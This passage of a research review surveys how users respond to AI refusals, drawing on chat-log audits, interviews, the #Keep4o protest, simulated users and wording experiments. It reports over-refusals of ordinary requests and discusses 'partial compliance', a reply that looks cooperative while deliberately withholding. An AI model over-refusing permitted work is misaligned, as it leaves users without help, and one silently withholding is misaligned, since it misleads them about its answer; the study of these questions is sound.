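To see what comes before hostility, the auditors took 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. They estimated how the odds that the user's message matched the word list varied with features of the reply.

After a refusal, the odds that a message matched the list were 1.97 times as high as after other replies (95% confidence interval 1.85 to 2.10). This odds ratio is adjusted for whether the reply apologised or hedged, its length, its position in the conversation and the length of the conversation. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and for rare events, doubling the odds almost doubles the chance. If 1.6% of messages match the list, the odds are 1.6 ÷ 98.4, or about 0.016. Multiplying those odds by 1.97 gives about 0.032, which corresponds to a chance of about 3.1%.

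The actual percentages are probably close to those in the example. About 1.8% of all next messages matched the list, and the unadjusted odds ratio for refusals was 2.17. If one in ten of the assistant's replies was a refusal, then about 3.4% of messages after refusals matched, compared with 1.6% after other replies. If refusals were one in 20 replies, the first figure would be 3.6%, and if they were one in five, it would be 3.1%. So about 97% of the users who wrote back after a refusal sent nothing that matched the list.

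The pairs also exclude users who left without writing back, and refusals make leaving more likely. Kireyev's figures for Vicuna-13b, the model behind about half of the replies in these conversations, suggest that 22% of users wrote again after a refusal and that 30% would have done so after an answer. At those rates, about 7 of every 1,000 refusals would lead to a matching message, compared with about 5 of every 1,000 answers. This calculation is rough because Kireyev studied only the first replies to risky prompts, but it suggests that part of the doubling arises because more of the users who would not have sent a matching message leave after a refusal.

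### Whether the refusal causes the hostility

People who would be hostile anyway may get more refusals. Someone who opens with a jailbreak is more likely to be refused than someone who asks for a recipe, and more likely to send another jailbreak.

The auditors tested this by adding the user's previous message to the analysis. If that message had matched the word list, the odds that the next one would match were 26.6 times as high. Adjusting for the previous message reduced the odds ratio for refusals from 1.97 to 1.72 (1.61 to 1.83). The ratio for the moderation system's harassment label fell from 1.84 to 1.60. Earlier hostility therefore explains some, but not most, of the association.

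The request itself could explain much of the rest, because the analysis does not adjust for what the user asked. Suppose a model refuses to write a violent scene about a soldier, and the user repeats the request with some of the soldier's dialogue. If the soldier swears, the second message matches the list, even though the user has only reworded the request. Adding "without any warnings" to a request counts as a jailbreak, and "stop apologizing" would be a complaint as defined here. The moderation label has the same weakness, since a second request for a racist story is as toxic as the first.

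The auditors' refusal detector also makes errors. About 77% of the replies it marked were real refusals. One of the patterns it searches for is "As an AI language model, I", which can also introduce an answer.

A stronger test would apply Kireyev's method to hostility and count only the insults and threats in users' next messages.

### Hostility that comes first

The word list matched 2.43% of opening messages and 1.61% of second messages. Opening messages account for roughly three-fifths of all matches because every conversation has one and many have no other messages. These opening-message matches cannot be responses to a refusal in the same conversation, although a few users may have been refused in an earlier one.

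The highest rate of hostility for any model was 13 times the lowest. For opening messages alone, it was more than 15 times the lowest, even after the auditors removed duplicates. Users write these messages before the model replies, so the differences between models mostly reflect which users each model attracted.

Researchers who read flagged conversations in 2024 traced most of the toxicity to users. Users usually demanded or provoked the model's toxic replies, and their own toxic messages often came at the start of a conversation. Later messages were often milder, partly because the model had not met the request and the user had stopped. This agrees with Kireyev's later finding that most refused conversations end with the refusal.

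The same researchers had a category for emotional reactions. Every user in it was upset with the model, commonly because it had refused. One user asked how Spotify stores a certain file. The model replied that it had no access to that information, and the user swore at it and told it to "consider learning more". This is a clear case of retaliation, and the refusal was probably unexpected, because the question was an ordinary technical one. But another user swore at a model that had supplied, or at least tried to supply, the code they wanted, so a poor answer can provoke the same reaction.

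The 2024 study shows little sign of compensation. Users seldom apologized, and most apologies came from the models. After their first message, users addressed the model as "you" more often, and they tended to add "please" only later in the conversation. The researchers suggest that people start by treating the model as a machine and gradually treat it more like a person. If so, a "please" after a refusal may reflect this gradual change rather than the refusal itself. A test of compensation would need to compare the second messages of users who were refused with those of users who got an answer.

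### Hostility that builds up

Hostility rises again after the second message. The auditors divided the word list into coercion, such as jailbreaks and demands, and a more emotional group they describe as insults and threats. Coercion fell from 1.14% of first messages to 0.53% of second messages, then rose only to 0.74% by the twelfth. The emotional group rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth ones.

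In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the emotional group rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages, so the increase is not due to calm users leaving early. The auditors conclude that frustration accumulates during a session.

Liu and colleagues' hand-labelled conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M are consistent with growing dissatisfaction. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards, and most of it was negative. However, the conversations came from a set that other researchers had chosen because it contained feedback.

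If refusals cause the build-up, it fits the frustration account better than expectancy violations theory. Failures add up in the frustration account, whereas expectancy violations theory implies that repeated refusals become less surprising.

The evidence for this is weak, because the rise was measured across all long conversations, not only those with repeated refusals. The label "insults and threats" is also misleading. Insults and threats together match only about 0.11% of user messages, so most matches in the emotional group must be profanity, and few of those are aimed at the assistant. A long story whose characters swear more as the plot develops would produce the same pattern.

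### Why apologetic models meet less hostility

The auditors found a similar association for apologies. The next message matched the word list after 3.16% of replies with an apology and 1.66% of those without one. With full controls, the odds of a match were 1.56 times as high after an apology, or 1.25 times as high when the auditors also controlled for the user's earlier hostility. The association remained when they left out refusals, which often contain the word "sorry", so refusals alone do not explain it.

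Yet users were less hostile overall to models that apologised more often. Both results can be true if the models attract different users, as this invented example shows.

| | Replies with an apology | Hostility after an apology | Hostility after other replies | Hostility overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Model B | 5% | 6% | 3% | 3.2% |

In this example, users of each model are twice as likely to be hostile after an apology. Model A apologises four times as often as model B, but its users are still hostile less often because they are calmer to begin with. In the real data, the odds of hostility were also higher after an apology for 20 of the 23 models the auditors analysed separately, and differences between models mostly reflected their users. Someone who compared only the models' averages might wrongly conclude that apologies calm people down.

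The logs don't show that apologies make people angry either, because assistants often apologise when a user has just pointed out a mistake. The word list misses a message such as "that's still wrong", but the user who writes it is already annoyed and may swear when the next attempt fails too. In a sample of real apologies, 57% came with a refusal or some other reply that did not answer the user. Such an apology may only be a sign that the assistant has not solved the problem. That would also fit the student histories, in which students used ChatGPT more after apologies that came with a correction. Experiments that vary only the wording are a better test of the apology's own effect.

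### Dispute without hostility

Users can also object to a refusal without being rude. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The pairs come from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly. A language model labelled each next message in one of these ways:

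- Accepting means carrying on without questioning the reply.
- Checking means asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- Challenging means saying that the reply is wrong, or offering a correction or alternative.
- Everything else, including messages that do not respond to a checkable claim, is "not qualifying", and the main analysis leaves it out.

The table shows how refusals relate to checking and challenging. A value of 2 for challenging means that the ratio of challenges to acceptances was twice as high after a refusal as after other replies. The estimates adjust for the topic of the opening message, the model, and the reply's length and place in the conversation. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

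| Conversations | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.83 (1.59 to 2.10) | 2.09 (1.82 to 2.39) |
| ShareChat | 1.87 (1.57 to 2.23) | 2.36 (1.99 to 2.79) |
| WildChat | 1.76 (1.34 to 2.31) | 1.55 (1.26 to 1.90) |
| Seeking information | 1.83 (1.46 to 2.29) | 2.93 (2.32 to 3.71) |
| Technical help | 1.30 (0.83 to 2.05) | 0.90 (0.64 to 1.26) |

Even with these ratios, more than half of refused users would probably carry on without visibly objecting. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of all qualifying replies. Applying the ratios for all conversations to that figure suggests that they would check or challenge around 42% to 46% of refusals.

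Refusals stood out most when people were seeking information, where a refusal was associated with a rise of 17.4 percentage points in challenges but only 3.5 points in checks. This was one of the few differences between checking and challenging that remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. People may challenge these refusals because they see nothing wrong with a factual question, but Biswas and Lin did not measure what users expected. Refusals had no clear association with either response when people wanted technical help, which would include the question about the Python process.

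The sample probably contains few bare refusals, because a reply had to make a checkable claim or recommendation to qualify, and "I can't help with that" contains little that a user could check. The 2,159 refusals in the main analysis are therefore probably mostly partial refusals or statements about what the assistant can do. A user who answers "You can open this file, you did it yesterday" is challenging such a statement, perhaps politely. In a small sample of the replies that the detector marked as refusals, only about 75% were real refusals.

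Like hostility, dispute is concentrated in certain conversations. Users challenged 34.6% of replies when they had challenged the previous one, compared with 10.1% when they had accepted it. About three-quarters of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, so most of it exists because some conversations contain more dispute throughout, and only a small part depends on the order of the messages. The strong link between one hostile message and the next in the audit may have a similar cause.

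Objections to justified refusals appear to be a small part of all negative feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% contained negative feedback and 1% positive. They then collected about 186,000 exchanges with clear feedback and used a language model to identify those in which the user objected to a justified refusal. The model flagged about 572, or 0.3%. This figure excludes objections to mistaken refusals, which are the refusals most likely to be unexpected.

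Even so few objections can affect a model trained on users' reactions. Peng and colleagues used the exchanges to train two reward models, which score replies so that developers can train an assistant to produce better ones. The smaller model scored a proper refusal above an improper answer in 90.4% of tests when they corrected the 572 cases, but in only 28.5% when they did not. An assistant trained with the uncorrected scores would learn to comply with requests it should refuse.

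### How rare retaliation is

The logs offer some evidence that refused users reciprocate with hostility. Hostile messages are more common after refusals, earlier hostility does not fully explain the difference, and cases such as the Spotify question show that some users do retaliate. But no one has yet separated retaliation from repeated requests for toxic material, so the odds ratio of 1.72 does not measure how much retaliation refusals cause.

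Retaliation is also rare. Even if every match to the word list is genuine, insults and threats account for about 1 in 900 user messages. Adding profanity aimed at the assistant brings the total to about 2 in 1,000. If a refusal doubled that rate, about 4 in 1,000 users who wrote back would be abusive. Since most refused users do not write back, that is roughly one abusive message for every 1,000 refusals. The word list misses some abuse, including sarcasm, so the true number is probably higher. But it would have to be many times higher to approach the number of users who ask again or escalate.

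The logs also do not record how much each user valued the assistant, so expectancy violations theory, frustration and reactance could each explain an overall increase in hostility.

Both detectors would miss milder reciprocity. The predicted reply from Karl, the new user with two other assistants open, was "Useless.", but the word list counts "useless" as an insult only in phrases such as "you are useless" or "useless bot". A curt reply with no insult would be even harder to detect.

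## Interviews, surveys and simulated users

Chat logs record what refused users typed, but not what they had expected or why so many of them stopped typing. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) put such questions to people who use AI assistants for mental health support. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

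Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. The survey described refusals that other people had received and asked how harmful or helpful each would be, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The researchers took these descriptions from news reports and Reddit posts, which tend to cover bad experiences. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral, though individual ratings varied widely. Both groups together expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the first few hours (3.49).

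Tang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it fails to engage with the request in a way that meets the user's expectations, even if it only changes the subject. Every refusal in their study therefore falls short of the user's expectations by definition, so the study can't compare expected refusals with unexpected ones.

### Five phases of a refusal

Tang and colleagues used the interviews to divide a refusal into phases: the expectations people form beforehand, the trigger, the wording, the referral elsewhere and the aftermath.

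Users formed their expectations in many ways. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talk to AI characters, and his friends had told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of ChatGPT as something like a friend. Another man reasoned that if Google knows a lot, AI should know everything about mental health. A woman with a disability talked to a chatbot to save her limited energy for the people in her life.

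Some of these expectations were about what the assistant owed users. When ChatGPT refused to discuss something, the man who saw it as a friend thought "how dare you?" and felt that it was "not supposed to limit our conversation". His anger could have come from entitlement as much as from surprise.

Assistants often refused because they misread what the user wanted. A man over 65 told an assistant that one drink now tires him more than several did when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which he hadn't asked for, and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt that the assistant was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it. Tang and colleagues do not report what he did next.

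A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her, "I can't break curses for you," which she had not asked it to do. It also offered to talk about fiction instead, which she found insulting. She blamed the refusals on Western assumptions about religion and moved to Google's Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but could at least guide her. Both cases look like over-refusals.

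The effect of a refusal's wording depended on more than whether it was blunt or gentle. The woman with a disability felt ashamed when she first met blunt refusals, but she came to prefer them because she could tell what was happening. Gentler refusals changed the subject with stock phrases, which she gradually learned to recognise, and she said they polluted the voice that was supposed to support her. The woman who asked about the prayer heard blunt refusals as messages from the company, in a different voice from the assistant's.

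Many refusals end by telling the user to seek professional help. The man who saw ChatGPT as a friend lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and he later decided the advice had been right. The woman with a disability was afraid to call 988, the American crisis line, because a call can bring the police. The professionals generally supported referrals because they thought it too risky to leave a crisis to an AI, but one said that being given only a phone number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

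After the refusals, people reacted in ways that could all appear in a log as no further messages. The man who saw ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad before he came to agree with it. Another man, who wanted help during an online argument, felt "kind of betrayed". He later told himself it was only a machine trying to be safe, but he still felt nobody could help him. The woman with the prayer went to a competitor.

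The man in the argument also saw the assistant as a tool. His case suggests that asking people whether they see it as a friend would miss some people who take a refusal personally.

### Valued assistants and angry users

Expectancy violations theory predicts that people who value the assistant will respond to a refusal with extra warmth, but none of the users quoted by Tang and colleagues describes doing so. The man who saw ChatGPT as a friend valued it as much as Ines, the regular user in the earlier example, did, but he reacted with anger. He later accepted the refusal, but the theory would class this as a change in violation valence, not compensation, because he had changed his mind about whether the refusal was bad.

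This is evidence against the idea that valuing an assistant makes a refusal easier to take. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the interviews record what people remember feeling, and someone who feels betrayed may still type a polite reply. There were also few users, and people with strong memories of a refusal were probably more likely to volunteer.

Many users feel some attachment to AI chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had recently used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including just for entertainment. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. About 17% often or sometimes felt judged after using it. The survey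 had no questions about refusals, so it can't show whether they caused that feeling.

### When the assistant itself changes

The best-documented reaction of attached users is the #Keep4o protest. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it on 13 February 2026. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. This switching was closer to a refusal than the removal of GPT-4o, which was not one.

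*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts, and 57,419 of the posts were clear enough to classify. The table gives the share of classified posts that contained each demand. A post could contain several.

| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 22% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 20% |
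| Stop switching models, adding restrictions or otherwise changing how the model behaves | 10% |
| Pay users or otherwise make good their losses | 0.5% |

These figures are provisional because a language model, GPT-4o mini, did the sorting, and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it identified demands. They suggest that the protest consisted mainly of complaints and appeals, with little attempt to punish the company.

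Some of the appeals were gentle. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and wrote, "Please let us choose the earlier model again." Others accused OpenAI of cruelty. In many posts, people expressed affection for the model and anger at the company, much as the woman with the prayer separated the assistant's voice from the corporate one. If users see the assistant and its provider as separate, they can stay warm towards the assistant they value while attacking the provider, and a log of their messages to the assistant would not include those attacks.

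Reactance may also explain part of the protest. In the 1,482 early posts studied in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 16 of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" (52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. However, someone who describes a change as forced may already be thinking about rights, so the wording doesn't establish what caused the protest.

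Surprise seems to have mattered less than the theory implies. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, when users had about two weeks' notice, and not in August, when the model disappeared with the launch of its successor. By February the movement was also better established and the loss looked permanent, so notice was not the only difference between the two events. Some users also felt entitled to keep a model that OpenAI had already brought back once, and TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* reports that they saw its withdrawal as a broken promise, which they could resent even though they knew it was coming.

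### Leaving the provider

Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu classified were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. One explanation, proposed in the study of early posts, is that users thought of their companion as inseparable from ChatGPT and so saw no way to move it to another service. The low share could also reflect the sample, because a protest hashtag attracts people who are still trying to change the company's mind and misses those who leave quietly.

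Some people did leave. BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) describes Rae, who had fallen in love with Barry, a character she talked to on GPT-4o. When a newer version of ChatGPT refused to act like Barry, she found it "really rude". She then moved Barry's memories to a platform she had built with the chatbot's help. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users were doing something similar.

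Rae valued the old model highly but was unhappy with the new one, which for her may have been a different and less rewarding partner. We therefore can't infer from her departure how people treat a valued partner that refuses them.

Other users cancelled their subscriptions, including one whose newer model would not identify itself as Avery, the user's companion on GPT-4o. Cancelling costs the provider money, so it can be retaliation, but customers also cancel services that no longer do what they want. One user said that GPT-4o had been the only reason to keep paying. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to ask people why they cancelled and count those who would have cancelled anyway.

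### Simulated users who follow a script

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, studied difficult conversations without human users. They started with 298 written dialogues, most of them about wrongdoing or moral problems. In one, a person breaks something in a shop and leaves without paying. They used GPT-4o to turn each dialogue into a persona with a background, a typical vocabulary, an attitude to the assistant and a likely goal. A language model then played that persona in conversations with five chatbots.

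The researchers also gave the simulated user a new instruction for each fifth of the conversation, measured by dividing the turn number by the conversation's length. The schedule for a six-turn conversation is as follows:

| Turn | What the simulated user must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Raise a morally complicated situation with mild detachment or confusion |
| 2 | Pass judgement and start to disown responsibility |
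| 3 | Express blame, disdain or frustration |
| 4 | Challenge the assistant directly and justify doing nothing |
| 5 and 6 | Restate the position with finality, sounding tired or disengaged |

The prompt required the model to keep an adversarial tone throughout. Escalation here means growing anger and defiance, which is broader than pressing a refused request.

Deng and colleagues conclude that a refusal repeated word for word leads to an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or stops interacting while the chatbot's position stays the same. In their example, a user argues that a shop has insurance and then that nobody was hurt, and the chatbot answers both times, "I cannot encourage illegal behavior."

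This would plausibly irritate a person, but the simulation can't show that it does. The simulated user expressed more anger on turn 3 because its instructions called for it. Anger and disgust peaked around turns 3 and 4 and gave way to a neutral tone at the end, also as instructed. A model with the same instructions would probably have produced much the same pattern even if the chatbot had apologised or varied its refusals.

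Deng and colleagues also ran every persona without the schedule, and the results count against their claim. The simulated users' emotions stayed roughly flat, even though the chatbots still got stuck in repeated refusals. The rate was the same with and without the schedule for GPT-4o (10% of conversations) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (29%), and it was higher without the schedule for Emotional-Llama-8B (62% against 54%). If repetition alone made simulated users escalate, the ones without the schedule should have escalated too.

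In one pair of conversations, the persona was a man who threatened to hurt his girlfriend. In the conversation without the schedule, the chatbot gave almost the same refusal twice near the end. Deng and colleagues say that this conversation settled down without escalating further, and they credit the repeated refusals and redirections with keeping it from going on.

The simulated users also had to write a message on every turn, so they could not leave the conversation. In Kireyev's logs, most refused users stopped writing and few escalated, so a simulated user who always keeps writing and escalates resembles a small minority of real ones.

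The design is better suited to testing how chatbots cope with a user who is becoming more hostile. With the schedule, the share of GPT-4o's conversations that contained at least one failure, such as contradictory advice or shallow sympathy, rose from 64% to 77%. Deng and colleagues built the simulator for this kind of test and say they did not intend it to reproduce real users faithfully. To find out whether repetition provokes people, researchers would have to give some real users the same refusal twice and others two different refusals, and leave all of them free to stop.

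## Experiments and preference votes on how refusals are worded

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several styles of refusal. The table illustrates them with invented replies to the programmer's question, "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" The last row is a full answer for comparison.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
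| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that because instructions for killing could cause harm." |
| Redirection | "I can't give instructions for that, but I can suggest some general reading about Python." |
| Partial compliance | "Programs can freeze while they wait for something that never arrives. Operating systems have ways to close them, though you may lose unsaved work." |
| Full answer | "On Linux or a Mac, type pkill -f and then the name of your script." |

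Nothing in the partial answer shows that anything was withheld, so the programmer may reach the end before noticing that the command is missing. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and they count it as a refusal.

Other researchers would classify the partial answer in the table differently. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) calls a reply a refusal only if it turns the task down, and a disclaimer if it mentions a limit but still attempts the task. The partial answer mentions no limit, so it would probably count as an ordinary answer. Li and colleagues look at how much of the requested task a reply delivers, and would probably class this one as a refusal that supplies an alternative. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* covers a wider range of requests, including "Name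 Earth's two moons", where a direct answer would spread false information. A finding about "refusals" in one of these studies may therefore not apply to the replies in another.

### Ratings of each style

Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran an early experiment on the wording of refusals, with one study on requests that a model is unable to fulfil and another on requests that social policies forbid. They compared four styles, which they called baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the baseline style, a brief denial without a reason, the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

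Zheng and colleagues adapted their first three styles from that experiment and added partial compliance. They used GPT-4o to generate questions that look neutral, and paired each with a harmless motive and a harmful one. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or from someone who wants to use them against a group of people. Human reviewers checked that the motives were clear.

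The 480 participants, all in the United States, each judged eight replies, or 3,840 in total. They chose topics from a list, read a question and a motive to imagine having for asking it, then saw a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance. Each person saw four full answers and four refusals, one in each style. They rated every reply from 1 to 7 on measures such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the assistant again.

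People rated all four kinds of refusal below a full answer. Bare refusals did worst, followed by redirections and then refusals that gave reasons, which scored slightly higher than redirections, particularly on transparency. Partial compliance did best, and on every positive measure its drop from a full answer was less than half that of a bare refusal.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as a reduction of more than 50% in negative perceptions. The percentage refers to how far each style's ratings fall below those of a full answer, not how many people were unhappy. For example, if a full answer scored 6 for helpfulness and a bare refusal scored 3, partial compliance would score more than 4.5.

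The user's motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall. One likely reason is that both motives came with the same neutral question. Someone who asks for classic jokes has little reason to expect a refusal, whatever they plan to do with the jokes. Participants also only imagined the motive, and the researchers could not check that they kept it in mind.

A more detailed analysis did find an effect of motive. People with a harmful motive rated refusals worse than people with a harmless one did, the opposite of what would happen if people accepted refusals they deserved. Both groups still rated partial compliance as the best type of refusal.

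The best predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched what the person had expected. This seems to support expectancy violations theory, but people reported the match after reading the reply, so disliking a reply may have led them to say it wasn't what they expected.

### Reasons that stop helping

Giving a reason for a refusal can lose its effect when refusals are frequent. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, some participants saw refusals with a short reason, either that the assistant had found conflicting information or that it had not found enough. Among participants who saw only two refusals, a reason raised average satisfaction with a refusal from about 1.2 to 1.91 out of 5. Among those who saw four, it raised satisfaction only to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance.

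The people who received four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, so the reasons may have begun to seem formulaic. The woman with a disability who described her experience of mental health chatbots had also learned to recognise the stock phrases in gentle refusals. If repetition is the problem, a reason that refers to the details of each request should keep its effect longer. But four refusals may make an assistant seem less capable, however well it explains them.

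Refusals satisfied participants less than wrong answers did, even when the refusals gave a reason. Participants could often tell that something was wrong with the false answers, since they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones. But true answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones on satisfaction, while answers of both kinds averaged about 1.9 points higher than refusals.

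Nahar and colleagues expected this preference to be strongest among people who dislike uncertainty, whom they identified with a short questionnaire, but it was about the same for everyone. People who disliked uncertainty did rate the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the assistants that refused.

The researchers had selected these general-knowledge questions, so a false answer had no consequences for the participants. A programmer who typed a wrong command from an assistant would soon find out that it didn't work, and might then wish the assistant had admitted it didn't know.

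### What models do by default

Zheng and colleagues also examined how nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, refuse when not told which style to use. They sent the models their own neutral questions and 440 others that look harmful but can be harmless in context. The GPT-4 models used bare refusals the most, while Claude tended to redirect. Models used partial compliance less often than the other styles, particularly when the prompt included a harmful motive.

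Newer models less often give bare refusals, those without a reason. Li and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them more recent, and found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. Only three models, all among the older ones, gave mostly bare refusals: GPT-4o (92% of its refusals) and two versions of Llama 3.1 (68% and 77%). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

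The experiments therefore use a baseline style that several recent models have largely abandoned. How an ethical reason compares with other reasons matters more for users of those models, but Zheng and colleagues put all reasons into one category.

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models and GPT-4o score each style to examine whether training might discourage partial compliance. Partial compliance often received the lowest score of the four refusal styles, and several scorers ranked bare refusals highest when the motive was harmful. But for prompts that looked harmful, two of the reward models scored a full answer highest whatever the motive.

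Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, the style people like best. However, participants rate only the response they received, and developers must also consider how someone with a harmful motive could use general information. A low score for partial compliance may be reasonable when the motive is known to be harmful, but it is harder to justify for a question like the programmer's.

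### Votes between two replies

Pasch studied people who had written their own prompts on Chatbot Arena, the part of the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M where visitors vote for the better of two replies or declare a tie. Pasch used 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor had sent only one prompt, and trained a classifier to sort the replies. In a test, the classifier agreed with Pasch's own labels for 88% of the replies.

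| Type of reply | Number of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% of the votes and technical refusals won 13%. The percentages in the table are higher, and ties are common, probably because the two models often refuse the same prompts. After adjusting for the models, the other reply, and the length and relevance of both replies, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

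Pasch explains this difference partly through Burgoon's work on expectancy violations, arguing that users expect an assistant to have technical limits, whereas an ethical refusal suggests that it has judged them. The votes do not record what users expected, though, and the prompts could also explain the difference. An assistant without live data can't give the current price of gold, so a rival that gives one may well be wrong, and the voter may know it. But if one model refuses to explain how to cheat in a video game and the other explains it, the second has given the voter what they asked for.

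#### Length and relevance

Longer ethical refusals were more likely to win, by 9 percentage points for an increase of one standard deviation in length, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals, perhaps because someone who wants live data has little use for a longer explanation of why the assistant doesn't have it.

Pasch also compared the embeddings of each refusal and its prompt to measure how similar they were in meaning. A refusal that mentions Python and frozen programs would score higher than "I can't help with that." An increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of winning by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 points for technical ones, which are small gains given how far refusals trail other replies.

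Longer refusals often contain reasons, alternatives or general information, so the effect of length could come from any of these. The chat logs showed no consistent effect of length on whether users left.

#### Prompts that look harmful

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation system on the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals, and it did not flag 70% of them. Many of the unflagged prompts were light-hearted or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes, so many of their refusals were probably over-refusals.

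Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. This would fit expectancy violations theory if people partly expect such refusals.

But these percentages do not account for whether the other model also refused. If both models are more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, refusals will lose less often there because fewer of them are compared with an answer. The tie rates suggest this, at 45% of votes on flagged prompts and 38% on unflagged ones. For requests about illegal activity, refusals won 15% of votes, lost 34% and tied in 51%. Comparing only the votes in which the other model answered would show how much of the difference comes from users accepting the refusal.

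The results also vary by subject in ways that are hard to interpret. Refusals won 17% of votes on prompts flagged for hate but only 5% on those flagged for sexual content. Each figure comes from about 40 prompts, so a few votes either way would change it considerably.

#### Refusals and market share

Someone who dislikes refusals could send only their risky requests to a more permissive assistant. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this possibility using votes from the same website, now called LMArena. They built a discrete choice model, which estimates how people weigh the features of their options. It covers both whether users send a risky or a safe prompt and which reply they choose as better, given that a model may refuse.

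They found that proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares than open-source models, but also refused more often. Those refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If all providers had to follow the same moderation policy, open-source models would lose this advantage, and the market could become more concentrated around proprietary models.

A user who divides their requests in this way isn't necessarily angry with either assistant. They may send their work to one and their violent fiction to the other because each is better at that kind of request. In the first assistant's logs, such a user might abandon one conversation and return the next morning, as friendly as before.

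But the market shares come from votes, and a voter already has both replies on the screen. Customers who want to switch may have to pay for a second subscription or give up an assistant that remembers their earlier conversations. Many would probably put up with more refusals than the votes imply.

### Politeness, apologies and moral judgement

The styles in these studies differ in what they offer as well as in how polite they are. Cox and colleagues varied the tone more directly, although their chatbot gave advice and did not refuse anything. They asked 158 people to imagine situations in which they planned to ignore a sensible recommendation. In one, the person had high blood pressure and intended to have fries and a Coke for dinner. The chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles:

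- Blunt: "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke."
- Polite: a suggestion that left the choice open, sometimes after a phrase such as "I respect your choice".
- Staged slip: a show of hesitation in which the chatbot seemed to reveal its disapproval by accident and then made a gentler suggestion.

The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Blunt | Polite | Staged slip |
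|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Politeness reduced both anger and the sense of a threat to freedom, the two main signs of reactance here, but it also bored some participants. The staged slip made people about as angry as blunt advice did, even though it ended with a gentle suggestion. A refusal that first expresses disapproval and then offers help might anger users in the same way.

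None of the styles made people very angry, perhaps because they were imagining the situation and could have ignored the advice. A user can't ignore a refusal in the same way, because the assistant is withholding something. "I respect your choice" is also less convincing from an assistant that has just declined to help the user act on that choice.

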